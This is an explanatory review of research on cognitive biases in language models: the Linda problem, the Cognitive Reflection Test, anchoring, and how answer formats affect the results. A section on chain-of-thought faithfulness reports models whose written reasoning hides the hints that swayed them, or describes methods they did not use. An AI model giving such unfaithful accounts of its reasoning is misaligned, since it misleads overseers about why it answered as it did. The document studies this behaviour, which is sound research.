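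$$z = \frac{n_{21} - n_{12}}{\sqrt{n_{21} + n_{12}}}$$

Chance alone seldom produces a value beyond 2 in either direction.

One alteration replaced the tempting detail with an irrelevant one. For example, Kai is a community leader who is passionate about his Pacific Islander heritage. The original problem asks whether he is more likely to be a law enforcement worker, or a law enforcement worker who also takes part in cultural preservation groups. In the altered version, the extra detail is that he learns the ukulele. With no solved examples in the prompt, GPT-4o solved 360 of 400 problems only in the altered version and 5 only in the original (z = 18.6), so it failed at least 90 per cent of the original problems. With three solved examples, it got almost everything right in both versions.

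GPT-4o could evidently apply the rule but did not do so by default. The result is weaker evidence about the influence of particular words, because the alteration also makes the extra event less probable. Costello and Watts found that people, too, commit the fallacy less often when the extra event is less probable.

Jiang and colleagues tested the effect of the name "Linda" by placing one solved example before each of 500 problems, either the classic Linda problem or a version about a man called Bob. Mistral Large solved 286 problems only after the Linda example and 18 only after the Bob example. The Linda example helped significantly more than the Bob example in 16 of 18 comparisons. One of the two exceptions was GPT-4o answering directly.

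The researchers attribute this to the name, but the Bob example in their appendix also has a different biography and job, has a question about which statement is "more possible", and lists the correct statement second instead of first. Any of these changes could have affected the answers.

Jiang and colleagues' results on celebrities are also weaker than they report. A typical problem asked whether it was more likely that Taylor Swift's first show on a future tour would be a flop, or that it would be a flop but the tour would still sell over a million tickets. If her fame distracts a model, changing her name to "Lauren" should help. Jiang and colleagues write that the results confirmed this in all cases, but their full results show a significant difference in only 19 of 54 comparisons.

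Models did better when the prompt identified the question as a Linda problem about the conjunction fallacy. In Bose's disease problem, by contrast, naming the experiment made gpt-oss-120B answer more like the human participants, so a label can cue either the correct answer or the typical human one.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that language models are "not yet genuine reasoners", which they define as reasoners that give the same answer however a problem is worded. Many people would fail that test, and the researchers did not give their problems to people. The experiments do show that models' accuracy on the classic Linda problem overestimates their accuracy on variants of it.

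### Disguises and meaningless strings

*Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023), by Suri, Slater and colleagues, uses a new and simpler variant of the Linda problem. A woman with long hair and a colourful coat sits reading in the corner of a café, and the task is to say whether she is more likely to be an artist or an artist who likes to read. ChatGPT chose the artist who likes to read in 18 of 20 runs, and 10 of 20 people made the same choice. The other ten people all explained that a conjunction is less likely than one of its parts.

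Chadimová and colleagues gave the café problem to four models, 20 times each, and never got the correct answer. In 61 of the 80 runs the model chose the conjunction. In the other 19, Gemini declined to choose, which the researchers counted as wrong. They then replaced the suggestive words with meaningless strings, so that "artist" became "b321" and "reading" became "rfg5a". One version added neutral descriptions, such as "a property describing their hair", and the other gave only the strings. The number of correct answers rose to 13 of 40 with the descriptions and 14 of 40 without them. These similar totals come from very different results for the individual models:

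| Version of the café problem | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Gemini | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original words (correct out of 20) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Strings with neutral descriptions (out of 10) | 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Strings only (out of 10) | 3 | 1 | 10 | 0 |

Replacing suggestive words with strings did not remove the error in every model, which suggests that those words are not its only cause. GPT-4 needed the descriptions to do well, while Gemini did well only without them. Gemini explained one wrong answer by saying that the unknown string "4l5i" added a more specific detail, which made the option more likely, an error unrelated to stereotypes about artists. Reasoning tokens helped even when the problem was not disguised. On the original café problem, Gemini 2 Flash Thinking was right in 10 of 10 runs and o3-mini in 6 of 10.

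The researchers also put the description of the woman into a table, partly to rule out a misreading of "and". Five models got 11 of 50 answers right with ordinary words in the table and 32 of 50 with strings. But the answer options were still sentences, so a model could misread them as easily as before.

Models can still solve the famous Linda problem and fail an altered version of it. Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026), in *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, tested Jev, a model that returns a choice and a probability for each option instead of text. Jev chose correctly in all 500 runs of the original problem. On a version with a different occupation and activist group, it chose wrongly in all 500 runs, with an average confidence of about 95 per cent.

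Running one prompt 500 times reveals almost nothing about how a model answers other prompts, so Imperatrice and colleagues wrote 30 more scenarios. Jev was wrong in 54 per cent of these runs. It was always right on eleven scenarios and always wrong on nine. The order of the options also affected its accuracy, which was 52 per cent when the conjunction came second and 40 per cent when it came first. In two scenarios, reversing the order changed its accuracy from 0 to 100 per cent. A researcher who picked one scenario and one order could therefore have reported almost any error rate.

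### What a choice leaves out

A choice between two options shows which one was picked, but not by how much it was preferred or why. Jev's probabilities do not fill this gap. When Jev gives 94 per cent to "Linda is a bank teller", this is its probability that (a) is the right option to pick, not its estimate of the chance that Linda works in a bank.

The alternative is to ask for the two probabilities themselves and calculate P(A and B) − P(B). Any positive result breaks the rule. Suppose four people consider Linda:

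| Person | P(bank teller) | P(feminist bank teller) | Difference | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.05 | 0.04 | −0.01 | (a) |
| Ben | 0.05 | 0.06 | +0.01 | (b) |
| Cara | 0.05 | 0.40 | +0.35 | (b) |
| Dev | 0.05 | 0.04 | −0.01 | (b) |

Dev has the same beliefs as Ann, but he read (a) as "bank teller and not a feminist", to which he gives 0.05 − 0.04 = 0.01, so he picked the option he thought four times as likely. A forced choice puts Ben, Cara and Dev in the same group. Their stated probabilities show that Dev made no mistake about probability, Ben made a tiny one and Cara made a large one.

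The café problem shows why the size of the difference between the two probabilities matters. A woman reading in a café very probably likes to read. If a model assigns a probability of 0.20 to "artist" and 0.95 to such an artist liking to read, the conjunction has a probability of 0.19. The two options are almost equally probable, so a slight preference for the more detailed sentence is enough to produce the wrong choice in every run at temperature 0.

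Asking for numbers does not by itself prevent misreadings. If both statements appear on the same page, Dev may write 0.01 for (a) and 0.04 for (b), and so appear to break the rule by 0.03. A researcher could ask about each statement in a separate conversation, or also ask for the probability that Linda is a bank teller and not a feminist. (Jhang's comparison of statements rated separately and together, covered in the section on anchoring, is relevant here.) If Dev answered 0.01 to the added question, his answer for "bank teller" should be 0.05, the sum of 0.04 and 0.01. If he gave 0.01 for "bank teller" as well, that would show he had read it as "bank teller and not a feminist".

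Average estimates can break the conjunction rule even when most people's own estimates follow it. Suppose nine people give 0.10 to B and 0.08 to the conjunction, while a tenth gives 0.10 and 0.90. The averages are then 0.10 for B and 0.162 for the conjunction. Costello and Watts note that the reverse can also happen, with many individual violations and none in the averages. This matters when a model answers each question in a fresh conversation, because its answers do not come in natural pairs and the researcher must decide whether to compare single runs or averages.

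A respondent can also satisfy the conjunction rule without understanding probability, for example by answering 0.5 to every question. Researchers therefore check other equations that must hold among several probabilities.

### Probabilities from models

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 2 for probabilities of 24 pairs of events. Half concerned the weather on a random day in England in 2025, such as "cold" and "rainy". The others were political or economic. For each pair, the models judged the single events and combinations such as "A and B", "A or B" and "B and not A". The prompt allowed them to answer only with a number. The researchers then put the answers into equations that should come to zero, such as

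$$P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ and } B) - P(A \text{ or } B) = 0$$

$$P(A) + P(B \text{ and not } A) - P(A \text{ or } B) = 0$$

People's probability judgments, combined using the first equation, come close to zero on average because the equation adds two judgments and subtracts two. The second equation adds two and subtracts one, and its result comes out above zero. All four models showed the same pattern. The larger models' results were closer to zero, but no model was fully coherent.

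One explanation, which psychologists developed for people, is the Bayesian Sampler model. It supposes that a person has a coherent underlying probability θ but estimates it from a small number N of remembered or imagined cases, and mixes these with a prior that pulls the estimate towards one half. If β is the strength of the prior, the average judgment is

$$\frac{N\theta + \beta}{N + 2\beta}$$

Suppose Ann believes the probability that Linda is a bank teller is 0.05, the probability of the conjunction is 0.04, and β = 1. If she draws ten cases for "bank teller", her average judgment is (0.5 + 1)/12 = 0.125. The theory assumes she draws fewer cases for a conjunction, and with five her average judgment is (0.2 + 1)/7 = 0.171. Her average judgments would then break the conjunction rule by about 0.05, although her underlying beliefs obey it.

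Zhu and Griffiths suggest that language models may work in a similar way, since some researchers describe next-word prediction as an implicit form of Bayesian inference. They acknowledge that a rival theory, in which random noise is added to coherent probabilities, fits their data equally well. The pattern is also not very specific, because a respondent who always says 0.5 would come close to zero on the first equation and far above it on the second.

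Imannezhad and colleagues measured violations of the conjunction rule directly in GPT-5. They used an experiment in which Americans estimated, shortly before the 2020 presidential election, how likely Biden or Trump was to win particular states and combinations of states. Each participant gave 78 answers on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers matched 553 of these participants with one GPT-5 session each. The prompt gave the participant's age, gender, education and home state, followed by the original instructions.

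They scored each conjunction against both of its parts:

$$CF = \max\{P(A \text{ and } B) - P(A),\, 0\} + \max\{P(A \text{ and } B) - P(B),\, 0\}$$

If someone gives 40 to A, 60 to B and 45 to "A and B", the conjunction exceeds A by 5, so the score is 5 and the judgment is a single violation. If they give 65 to "A and B", the conjunction exceeds both parts, so the score is 25 + 5 = 30 and the judgment is a double violation. People broke the rule in 58.5 per cent of their conjunction judgments, and GPT-5 did so in 18.8 per cent. Of the judgments that broke the rule, 37 per cent of people's and 0.5 per cent of GPT-5's were double violations.

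These percentages count a violation of one point the same as a violation of 50, so they don't measure how far people or GPT-5 stray from the rule. GPT-5 also did better on the size of violations, with average scores close to zero, while people's scores varied widely. In another test, people and GPT-5 estimated the chances that Trump and that Biden would win the same state, which should add up to 100 per cent. People's totals were off by 25 points on average, and GPT-5's by almost nothing.

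GPT-5 could see its seven most recent answers, which may have helped it stay consistent. It may also have known the result of the election. To test whether that mattered, the researchers reran 100 sessions about the 2028 election with unnamed candidates. The violation rate fell to 12.9 per cent, so knowing the result does not explain the low rate.

The 18.8 per cent figure is not directly comparable with the error rates on Linda-style choices. GPT-5 is newer than the models that failed the café problem, it generated reasoning tokens, and the questions about states were not designed to elicit the error. None of these studies gave the same model the same events both as a choice and as a request for probabilities, so they cannot show how much of the difference comes from the answer format.

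In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) applied a more demanding test to seven recent models. Each prompt contained a short set of records, such as the past accuracy of a news source. In separate conversations, the model estimated the probability that a claim was true, the probability that the source was careful, and the probability of the claim given a careful source and given a careless one. Suppose a model puts the probability that the source is careful at 0.6, and the probability that the claim is true at 0.9 if the source is careful and 0.5 if it is careless. Its direct estimate for the claim should be 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. If that estimate is 0.80, the model is incoherent by 6 percentage points.

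GPT-6.1 Sol was off by 1.5 percentage points on average and Claude Opus 5.5 by 1.9. Potash also asked some questions in three wordings, to separate answers that vary with the wording from beliefs that conflict. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average gap, but GLM's mostly changed with the wording, while much of Gemini's persisted. Averaging several answers would therefore help more with GLM than with Gemini.

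Some items asked for the probability that several claims were all true. Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro tended to give a higher probability than their other answers implied, as people do with Linda, while Gemini tended to give a lower one. In every model, answers that differed more from the implied probability tended to be further from the true one, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. Numerical questions, unlike a choice between options, therefore let a researcher spot doubtful answers by comparing a model's estimates with one another, even without knowing the true probability.

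## The Cognitive Reflection Test: free answers, listed options and written reasoning

The Linda studies do not show how much the answer format matters. Psychologists have directly tested its effect on people taking the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), three short arithmetic problems that Frederick introduced in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (2005).

The best-known problem is the one about the bat and the ball, which together cost $1.10, with the bat a dollar dearer. The respondent has to find the price of the ball, and the answer that comes to mind is 10 cents. But then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. If the ball costs $x$ dollars, then

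$$x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10$$

so $2x = 0.10$, and the ball costs 5 cents.

The other two problems also have tempting wrong answers. If five machines make five widgets in five minutes, how long do 100 machines need to make 100 widgets? Many people say 100 minutes, but each machine makes one widget in five minutes, so the answer is 5 minutes. If a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days, when does it cover half the lake? The tempting answer is day 24, but the correct answer is day 47.

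Frederick meant the test to measure the ability or disposition to reflect on a question and resist the first answer that comes to mind. He found that scores predict choices in experiments on risk and other decisions. Psychologists often describe the tempting answer as the product of fast, automatic "System 1" thinking, and the right answer as the product of slow, deliberate "System 2" thinking. That description is an inference, since the test records only the answer. Some people who notice that 10 cents is wrong may still lack the algebra to find 5.

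People who get the problems wrong mostly make the same mistake, as one would expect of a bias. In a sample described in *A limitation of the Cognitive Reflection Test*, 28.3 per cent of people gave the right price for the ball, 68.1 per cent said 10 cents and 2.3 per cent gave another wrong answer.

### Open answers and listed options in people

Sirota and Juanchich (2018), in *Effect of response format on cognitive reflection*, randomly assigned 452 British adults to one of three versions of a seven-item test with the three original problems and four newer ones. One group wrote in their own answers, another chose between the right answer and the tempting wrong one, and a third chose among four options, which added the two most common other mistakes from an earlier study. A four-option version described in *Autistic people differ from non-autistic people subjectively, but not objectively*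 offers 10 pence, 5 pence, 9 pence and 1 penny as possible prices for the ball.

Everyone then completed five other measures that tend to correlate with CRT scores. These covered belief bias (the tendency to accept an argument as valid because its conclusion is believable), numeracy, open-minded thinking, paranormal beliefs, and a preference for a bowl with more winning tickets but a lower chance of winning.

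| | Open answer | Two options | Four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, average out of 6* | 2.8 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| Tempting answers, average out of 6* | 2.3 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Bat and ball: right answer | 39.5% | 29.0% | 38.0% |
| Bat and ball: tempting answer | 56.5% | 71.0% | 60.0% |
| Correlation of correct answers with belief bias | −0.36 | −0.51 | −0.52 |
| Average time, in minutes | 5.9 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

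*These rows leave out the seventh item, which listed three options even in the "open" version.

The number of correct answers did not differ significantly between the versions. Sirota and Juanchich calculated that their seven-item results were about 30 times more probable if the format made no difference than if it did. The two-option group chose the tempting answer significantly more often than either of the other groups on the seven-item test, but not on the original three problems alone. Part of that increase comes from the format, because the tempting answer was the only wrong option.

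The three versions were similarly reliable. Their correlations with the other five measures did not differ significantly either, but this is weaker evidence of equivalence because the study was large enough to detect only medium-sized differences between correlations, and the gap between −0.36 and −0.52 is smaller than that. The clearest difference was that both multiple-choice versions took less time than the open one.

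The averages also hide differences between items. On the second item, 49.7 per cent of the open group were right, and 15 per cent gave a wrong answer other than the tempting one. With two options, 66.5 per cent were right, about as many as if that 15 per cent had all switched to the correct answer. On the bat and ball problem, listing two options lowered the share of right answers by about ten points. With about 150 people in each group, the first change is larger than chance would usually produce, while the second is borderline. A study comparing the two formats on a single item could therefore have suggested that listing the options helps or that it hurts, depending on the item.

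People averaged 3.1 correct answers out of six on the two-option version, where random guessing would average three. They were not guessing, because their scores varied more than guessing would produce and correlated with their scores on the other measures. The average alone could not have shown this. On the four-option version, they averaged 2.8, well above the 1.5 expected from guessing.

A different drawback of open answers is that someone must interpret them. The bat-and-ball question asks for a number of cents, but some people wrote "0.05", presumably meaning dollars. Sirota and Juanchich counted such answers as correct. A strict rule would have moved 6 of the 58 correct answers and 9 of the 83 tempting but wrong ones into the category of "other" mistakes.

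Sirota and Juanchich found the similar scores surprising, because school mathematics tests are usually easier with listed options. A student can try each option in turn, or notice that their own answer is not on the list. Sirota and Juanchich suggest that neither helps much here, because the list includes the mistake people are likely to make. They recommend the four-option version, which is quicker to take and doesn't require anyone to interpret the answers.

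### From GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4

Binz and Schulz gave GPT-3 only the three original problems, which it had probably met in training. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2022), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models*, wrote 150 new ones, 50 modelled on each original. In one, a potato and a camera together cost $1.40 and the potato costs $1 more than the camera. They tested ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4, and compared the models' answers with those of 455 people, who each answered three problems. The later models are included because the paper was extended after its first version in 2022. The models answered in free text at temperature 0, and the researchers sorted the answers by hand into correct, tempting but wrong, and other.

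| | Correct | Tempting |
|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% |
| GPT-3 (davinci-003) | 5% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 59% | 15% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 96% | 0% |

The smallest models mostly gave answers that were neither correct nor tempting. GPT-1, for example, answered "a lot" when asked how long a growing colony of bats would take to half-fill a cave. The tempting answer made up less than 5 per cent of the smaller models' responses, 21 per cent for a mid-sized GPT-3, and 70 to 90 per cent for the largest GPT-3 models. A model has to follow a question fairly well to give the tempting answer, so a low rate of human-like errors can mean that a model is too weak to make them. The tempting answers suddenly became rare with ChatGPT.

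The largest GPT-3 models replied with a short phrase, such as "30 days", while 97 per cent of ChatGPT-3.5's responses and 85 per cent of ChatGPT-4's contained written reasoning steps. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski changed the instructions to test whether these steps explained the improvement.

The researchers first added "Let's use algebra to solve this problem" to GPT-3's prompts. Every response then contained written steps. Tempting answers fell from 80 to 29 per cent, and correct ones rose from 5 to 28 per cent. The remaining 43 per cent were other mistakes, because GPT-3 often set up or carried out the algebra badly. Writing out steps thus removed most of the human-like errors, but 72 per cent of responses were still wrong. A study that recorded only the bias would have overstated the improvement.

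They then told the ChatGPT models to give the shortest possible answer without explaining it, and neither model wrote out any steps. ChatGPT-3.5's share of correct answers did not change significantly, while ChatGPT-4's fell from 95 to 88 per cent and its share of tempting answers rose from 0 to 10 per cent. Most of the improvement over GPT-3 therefore did not depend on written steps.

A third experiment suggests another source of ChatGPT's high scores. When the prompt included solved problems of the same type, GPT-3's accuracy rose from 2 to 92 per cent on the widget problems after two examples, from 12 to 92 per cent on the lily-pad type after seven, and from 0 to 78 per cent on the bat-and-ball type after thirty. Each type has a simple recipe. For the lily pads it is the total time minus one, and for the bat and ball it is the total minus the difference, divided by two. ChatGPT's training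 data may have included enough such problems for it to learn the recipes, which would give it high scores without anything that Frederick would call reflection.

However, the newer models also did better on trick questions that need no arithmetic and have no common recipe, such as where on their bodies whales have their gills. (Whales have none.)

The change with size and training also appeared in other developers' models, but it was less orderly. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports tests of two OLMo 3 models on 200 variants of each CRT problem at many points during pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The smaller model mostly kept giving the tempting answer on the bat-and-ball and lily-pad problems. After enough training, the larger one switched back and forth between the tempting and the correct answer. A test of the larger model at one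 point in its training could therefore have shown either a strong bias or almost none.

### Listing the answers for a model

Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation*, turned the same 150 problems into multiple-choice questions, each listing the correct answer, the tempting one and two other wrong answers. They gave the questions to Jev, the model that returns a probability for each option and writes no text. Jev answered 99 per cent of them correctly, although it had failed more than half of its runs on new versions of the Linda problem.

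A model that had learned the recipes, or had learned only to avoid the obvious answer, could also score 99 per cent. Yang and colleagues therefore used control versions in which the tempting answer is correct, for example by removing the statement that the lily pads double. A model that always subtracted one from the total would fail these. Jev got 96 per cent right. In a first run it had scored 88 per cent, partly because some controls were ambiguous. In one, seven people tailor seven jackets in seven hours, and the question is how long they need to tailor four. The intended answer was four hours, but it is seven if each person makes a whole jacket.

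The researchers think that Jev did well because it only had to check the options. Checking that a 5-cent ball and a $1.05 bat add up to $1.10 is easier than working out the 5 cents. They compare Jev's 99 per cent with the 38 per cent scored by people who answered the open version, which mixes formats. Sirota and Juanchich's results suggest that four options would not have helped people much, but nobody knows how much they helped Jev, which can only choose from listed options. The 150 problems have also been on a public website for years, so Jev's developers may have trained it on them.

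### Asking a model not to show its working

Researchers often tell a model to answer with the letter only, to make scoring easy and to get its answer without written reasoning. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski confirmed that their instruction worked, but such instructions are less dependable with recent models.

Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, asked 29 models with downloadable parameters for the final answer alone, "without any working". On grade-school mathematics questions, an average of 43 per cent of replies still ran past 16 tokens, and 63 per cent of those contained at least one step of reasoning. The share of long replies ranged from none to all, depending on the model. Even when the prompt forbade working "under any circumstances", a third of replies were long.

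The researchers compared this with a forced answer, for which they wrote the opening of the answer into the model's reply and let the model add at most 16 tokens. On the competition mathematics questions that models had answered at length despite the request, accuracy was 38.0 per cent for the requested answers, 17.7 per cent for forced answers and 46.9 per cent when models were told to think step by step. Qwen4-Max, a commercial model with its reasoning mode switched off, seemed to gain only 2.7 points from step-by-step reasoning when compared with requested answers, but it gained 16.0 points compared with forced answers.

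Solved examples also change how much a model writes. When Ariel and colleagues put five questions with bare answers before the real one, the share of long replies fell from 43.7 to 4.0 per cent. A researcher who adds examples to a bias test only to show the answer format may therefore also remove the reasoning.

The flagship models of three leading developers no longer let users switch reasoning off. A one-letter reply from such a model may follow many reasoning tokens, so it isn't comparable to a one-letter reply from GPT-3. Forcing an immediate answer by starting the model's reply and cutting it short can also change how the model answers, apart from any effect of preventing reasoning.

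Whether researchers want a model to write out its reasoning before answering depends on their question. Someone who wants to know how a chatbot will behave with its users should let it answer as it normally does. Models generally did better on the misleading problems of Avena and colleagues when they reasoned first. The section on multiple-choice benchmarks covers whether longer reasoning reduces other biases.

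### Whether written steps show how the model reached its answer

Written reasoning may not show how a model reached its answer, although it seems to give an account that a letter choice cannot. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote out an equation for the bats in the cave and solved it. The short-answer experiment already casts some doubt on whether it solved the problem by algebra, because it did about as well without writing the algebra out.

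A more direct test uses paired prompts. The researcher asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a cue that points to one of the options, such as a remark that a professor favours C. If the model switches to C, the cue probably caused the change, and the researcher checks whether the written reasoning mentions it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main results. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues arranged the options in an initial set of questions so that the correct one was always in the same position, for instance B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that position on new questions where it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent. The models' explanations never mentioned the position and instead gave detailed arguments for the wrong answer.

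Chen and colleagues ran a similar test in 2025 on models trained to reason at length, adding hints about the answer to the prompt. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent. Barez and colleagues describe another example, in which a model received a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4, but an analysis of its internal computations indicated that it had worked backwards from the hint.

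A later study, *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), found a wider range when it tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. Among answers that a hint had changed, the share whose reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models. Young also reports that three ways of classifying the same responses gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

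Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, also compared the reasoning tokens with the visible answer in 10,506 cases where a model had chosen the wrong option that the hint suggested. Words related to the hint appeared only in the reasoning tokens in 55.4 per cent of these cases, in both places in 32.4 per cent, and in neither in 11.8 per cent. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B used such words in its reasoning 93 per cent of the time but never in its visible answers. A researcher who reads only the final explanation would miss the hint's influence in most of these cases.

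Young found these cases by searching for words such as "professor", "pattern" and "source". These words can appear for other reasons, and the search would miss a paraphrase of the hint. Some models may also have chosen the suggested option without any hint, since people and models make the same mistakes on hard questions for many reasons.

Barez and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is not enough to explain a model's answer without further checks. They also cite Zaman and Srivastava's warning that tests with hints can overstate the problem, because reasoning that omits a cue may still contain steps the model used. A model may also describe a method it did not use even when nobody has tried to mislead it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, its internal computations combined something like a remembered table of approximate sums with a more exact calculation. When asked how it got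 the answer, it described adding the digits and carrying the one.

Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written steps by interfering with those steps and checking whether the answer changes. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) applied this test to addition by OLMo 3 models. Suppressing the passages in which the fully trained model wrote out its carrying disrupted its answers more than suppressing random passages of the same kind, so the model depended on those steps. This dependence varied with the stage of training and was not visible from accuracy alone.

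The algebra experiment with GPT-3 was a crude version of this test, since adding written steps changed most of its answers. A more precise version, using the bat-and-ball problem, would change one line of the model's working, say from $2x = 0.10$ to $2x = 0.30$, and let the model continue. If it then answered 15 cents, it would be relying on that line, but if it still answered 5 cents, it would have reached the answer some other way, perhaps by correcting the error or reproducing a memorized answer.

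## Anchoring: how a number is asked for

Many everyday judgments are rough estimates. Unlike the problems in the Cognitive Reflection Test, they have no particular wrong answer that would reveal a bias, so a bias shows up only as a shift in the estimates. The best-known example is anchoring, in which people's estimates move towards a number they have just considered, even an arbitrary one.

Tversky and Kahneman demonstrated anchoring in 1974 with a wheel that stopped at 10 or 65. Participants first said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 per cent after a 10 and 45 per cent after a 65. This two-step procedure became standard. Psychologists have proposed two main explanations. People may start from the anchor and adjust too little, or considering whether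 the true figure could be 65 may remind them of facts that fit a high one.

### Turning two estimates into a score

The usual score is the anchoring index, the difference between the two median estimates divided by the difference between the two anchors. For the United Nations question it is (45 − 25)/(65 − 10), or 0.36. The index is 0 if the anchors had no effect and 1 if the median estimates differ by as much as the anchors. People typically score between 0.4 and 0.6, according to *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025).

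Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, uses a version with logarithms, which suits quantities of very different sizes:

$$AI = \frac{\ln(\text{estimate after high anchor}) - \ln(\text{estimate after low anchor})}{\ln(\text{high anchor}) - \ln(\text{low anchor})}$$

Suppose the true value is 100 and the anchors are 150 and 66.7, which are the true value multiplied and divided by 1.5. A model estimates 110 after the high anchor and 95 after the low one. The logarithm of the ratio between the estimates is 0.147 and that of the ratio between the anchors is 0.811, so the logarithmic index is about 0.18. The plain index, which uses differences instead of logarithms, is also about 0.18 (15/83.3), but the two differ when the estimates are far apart. Estimates of 300 and 100 score 2.4 on the plain index and 1.35 on the logarithmic one, so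 one extreme estimate distorts the average less on the logarithmic index.

Neither index uses the true value, so a model that answers 500 after both anchors scores 0, although 500 is badly wrong. A single pair of answers also isn't enough to distinguish anchoring from noise. If a model guesses at random and answers 300 one time and 100 the next, its index will be 1.35 or −1.35, depending on which guess followed the high anchor. Researchers therefore need many answers per question, or many questions.

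### Four ways to collect the number

Huang and colleagues stayed closest to the human procedure. They wrote 60 questions with the help of a language model, such as how many fjords there are in Norway, and asked a model each one in a two-turn conversation. The model first said whether the answer was higher or lower than, for example, 2,500, and then gave its own number. They did this 100 times with a high anchor and 100 times with a low one. Across 11 models, the average index ranged from 0.28 for DeepSeek-R1, which generates reasoning tokens, to 0.62 for a small Llama 3.2 model.

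Letting a model answer with any number can reveal a shift of any size in its typical answer. But the first turn stays in the conversation, so a model that has replied "Higher" to 2,500 contradicts itself unless its estimate is above 2,500. This may matter less than it seems, because when Huang and colleagues traced the internal computations of Llama 3.1 8B on six questions, the model's first reply had hardly any influence on its estimate. The question also gives no source for the 2,500, so a model could reasonably treat it as a hint.

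Huang and colleagues' score also counts movement away from the anchor as anchoring. On a few questions the estimates moved this way, which gives a negative index, and the researchers dropped the minus sign before averaging. Random variation can therefore only raise the average.

They also tried 40 questions without the comparison. The prompt mentioned an irrelevant number, such as "The slot machine stopped on 114", and then asked for a quantity such as the weight of a pelican. GPT-4o counted as anchored on 13 per cent of these questions, compared with 37 per cent in the two-step version. The two versions used different questions and different scores, so this is only rough evidence that the comparison causes part of the anchoring.

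A second method calculates the probability of each possible answer instead of having the model write one. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, put the wheel, the comparison and the request for an estimate in one prompt, then calculated how probable each of the 101 answers from "0%" to "100%" was as the next piece of text. Rescaling these probabilities to add up to one gives an average answer for each anchor. The study tested six small open models, from GPT-2 to Llama 2 7B, on five questions about groups of countries in the United Nations. With anchors of 10 and 65, the typical model's average answer differed by about 7 percentage points, compared with 20 points for people on the original question. Valencia-Clavijo left the original question out of the totals because the models might have memorised it.

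This method can detect shifts too small to change the most probable answer. It needs access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide, and it ignores any answer outside the list. The paper's significance tests also treat the 101 probabilities from one prompt as if they were separate observations, which Valencia-Clavijo acknowledges, so the tests reveal little about how the models would answer other questions.

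Whether a test finds anchoring bias can depend on whether it compares medians or averages. Suppose a model repeats the anchor one time in ten and otherwise estimates 40 per cent. The medians after anchors of 10 and 65 are both 40, so Huang and colleagues' index is 0. They also discard the highest and lowest 15 per cent of the answers, which would remove the repeated anchors. The averages are 37 and 42.5, a difference of 5.5 points, which is close to what Valencia-Clavijo found. A shift in the average may therefore mean that every estimate moved a little or that a few answers repeated the anchor.

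In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) turned 100 questions from human anchoring studies into multiple-choice items. Each had nine lettered options, including the true answer, both anchors and values in between. The prompt mentioned a slot machine that had landed on the anchor, and a control version replaced the number with a string of Xs of the same length. The researchers recorded the probabilities of the letters and averaged them over 20 random orders of the options. After a high anchor, the average answer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose by a fifth of the distance between the lowest and highest options. If the options ran from 15 to 49 days, that would be about 7 days.

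The control lets researchers measure the pull of each anchor separately, which the anchoring index can't do. It also provides a single token per answer, and Owusu and colleagues needed this to trace which internal connections carry the effect. However, a list that contains the right answer and a plausible range gives the model help it wouldn't have when estimating freely, and the model can't give an answer outside the list.

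Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct moved towards both the high and the low anchor on 66 per cent of questions with nine options, 40 per cent with five and 2 per cent with two. With two options, a high anchor on average lowered its answer. Llama 3.1 8B moved as expected on 87 per cent of questions with two options and 85 per cent with nine. A researcher who used only two options would have concluded that Llama was strongly anchored and Qwen was not. Rating scales can also hide an effect. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) collects its anchored estimates on an 11-point percentage scale, on which a shift of a few percentage points may not show.

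Jhang's method gets a spread of answers from models whose internal probabilities are hidden. One version of the prompt asks for a single number, while the other asks for five estimates, each weighted by the probability the model assigns to it. A program then calculates the weighted average. In one item, Tomasz spends his weekends hiking and keeps a list of birds he has seen. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 2 per cent when asked how likely it was that he drove a long-haul truck and belonged to a birdwatching club. When asked for five estimates, it gave 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 5 per cent, with a weighted average of 1.925 per cent.

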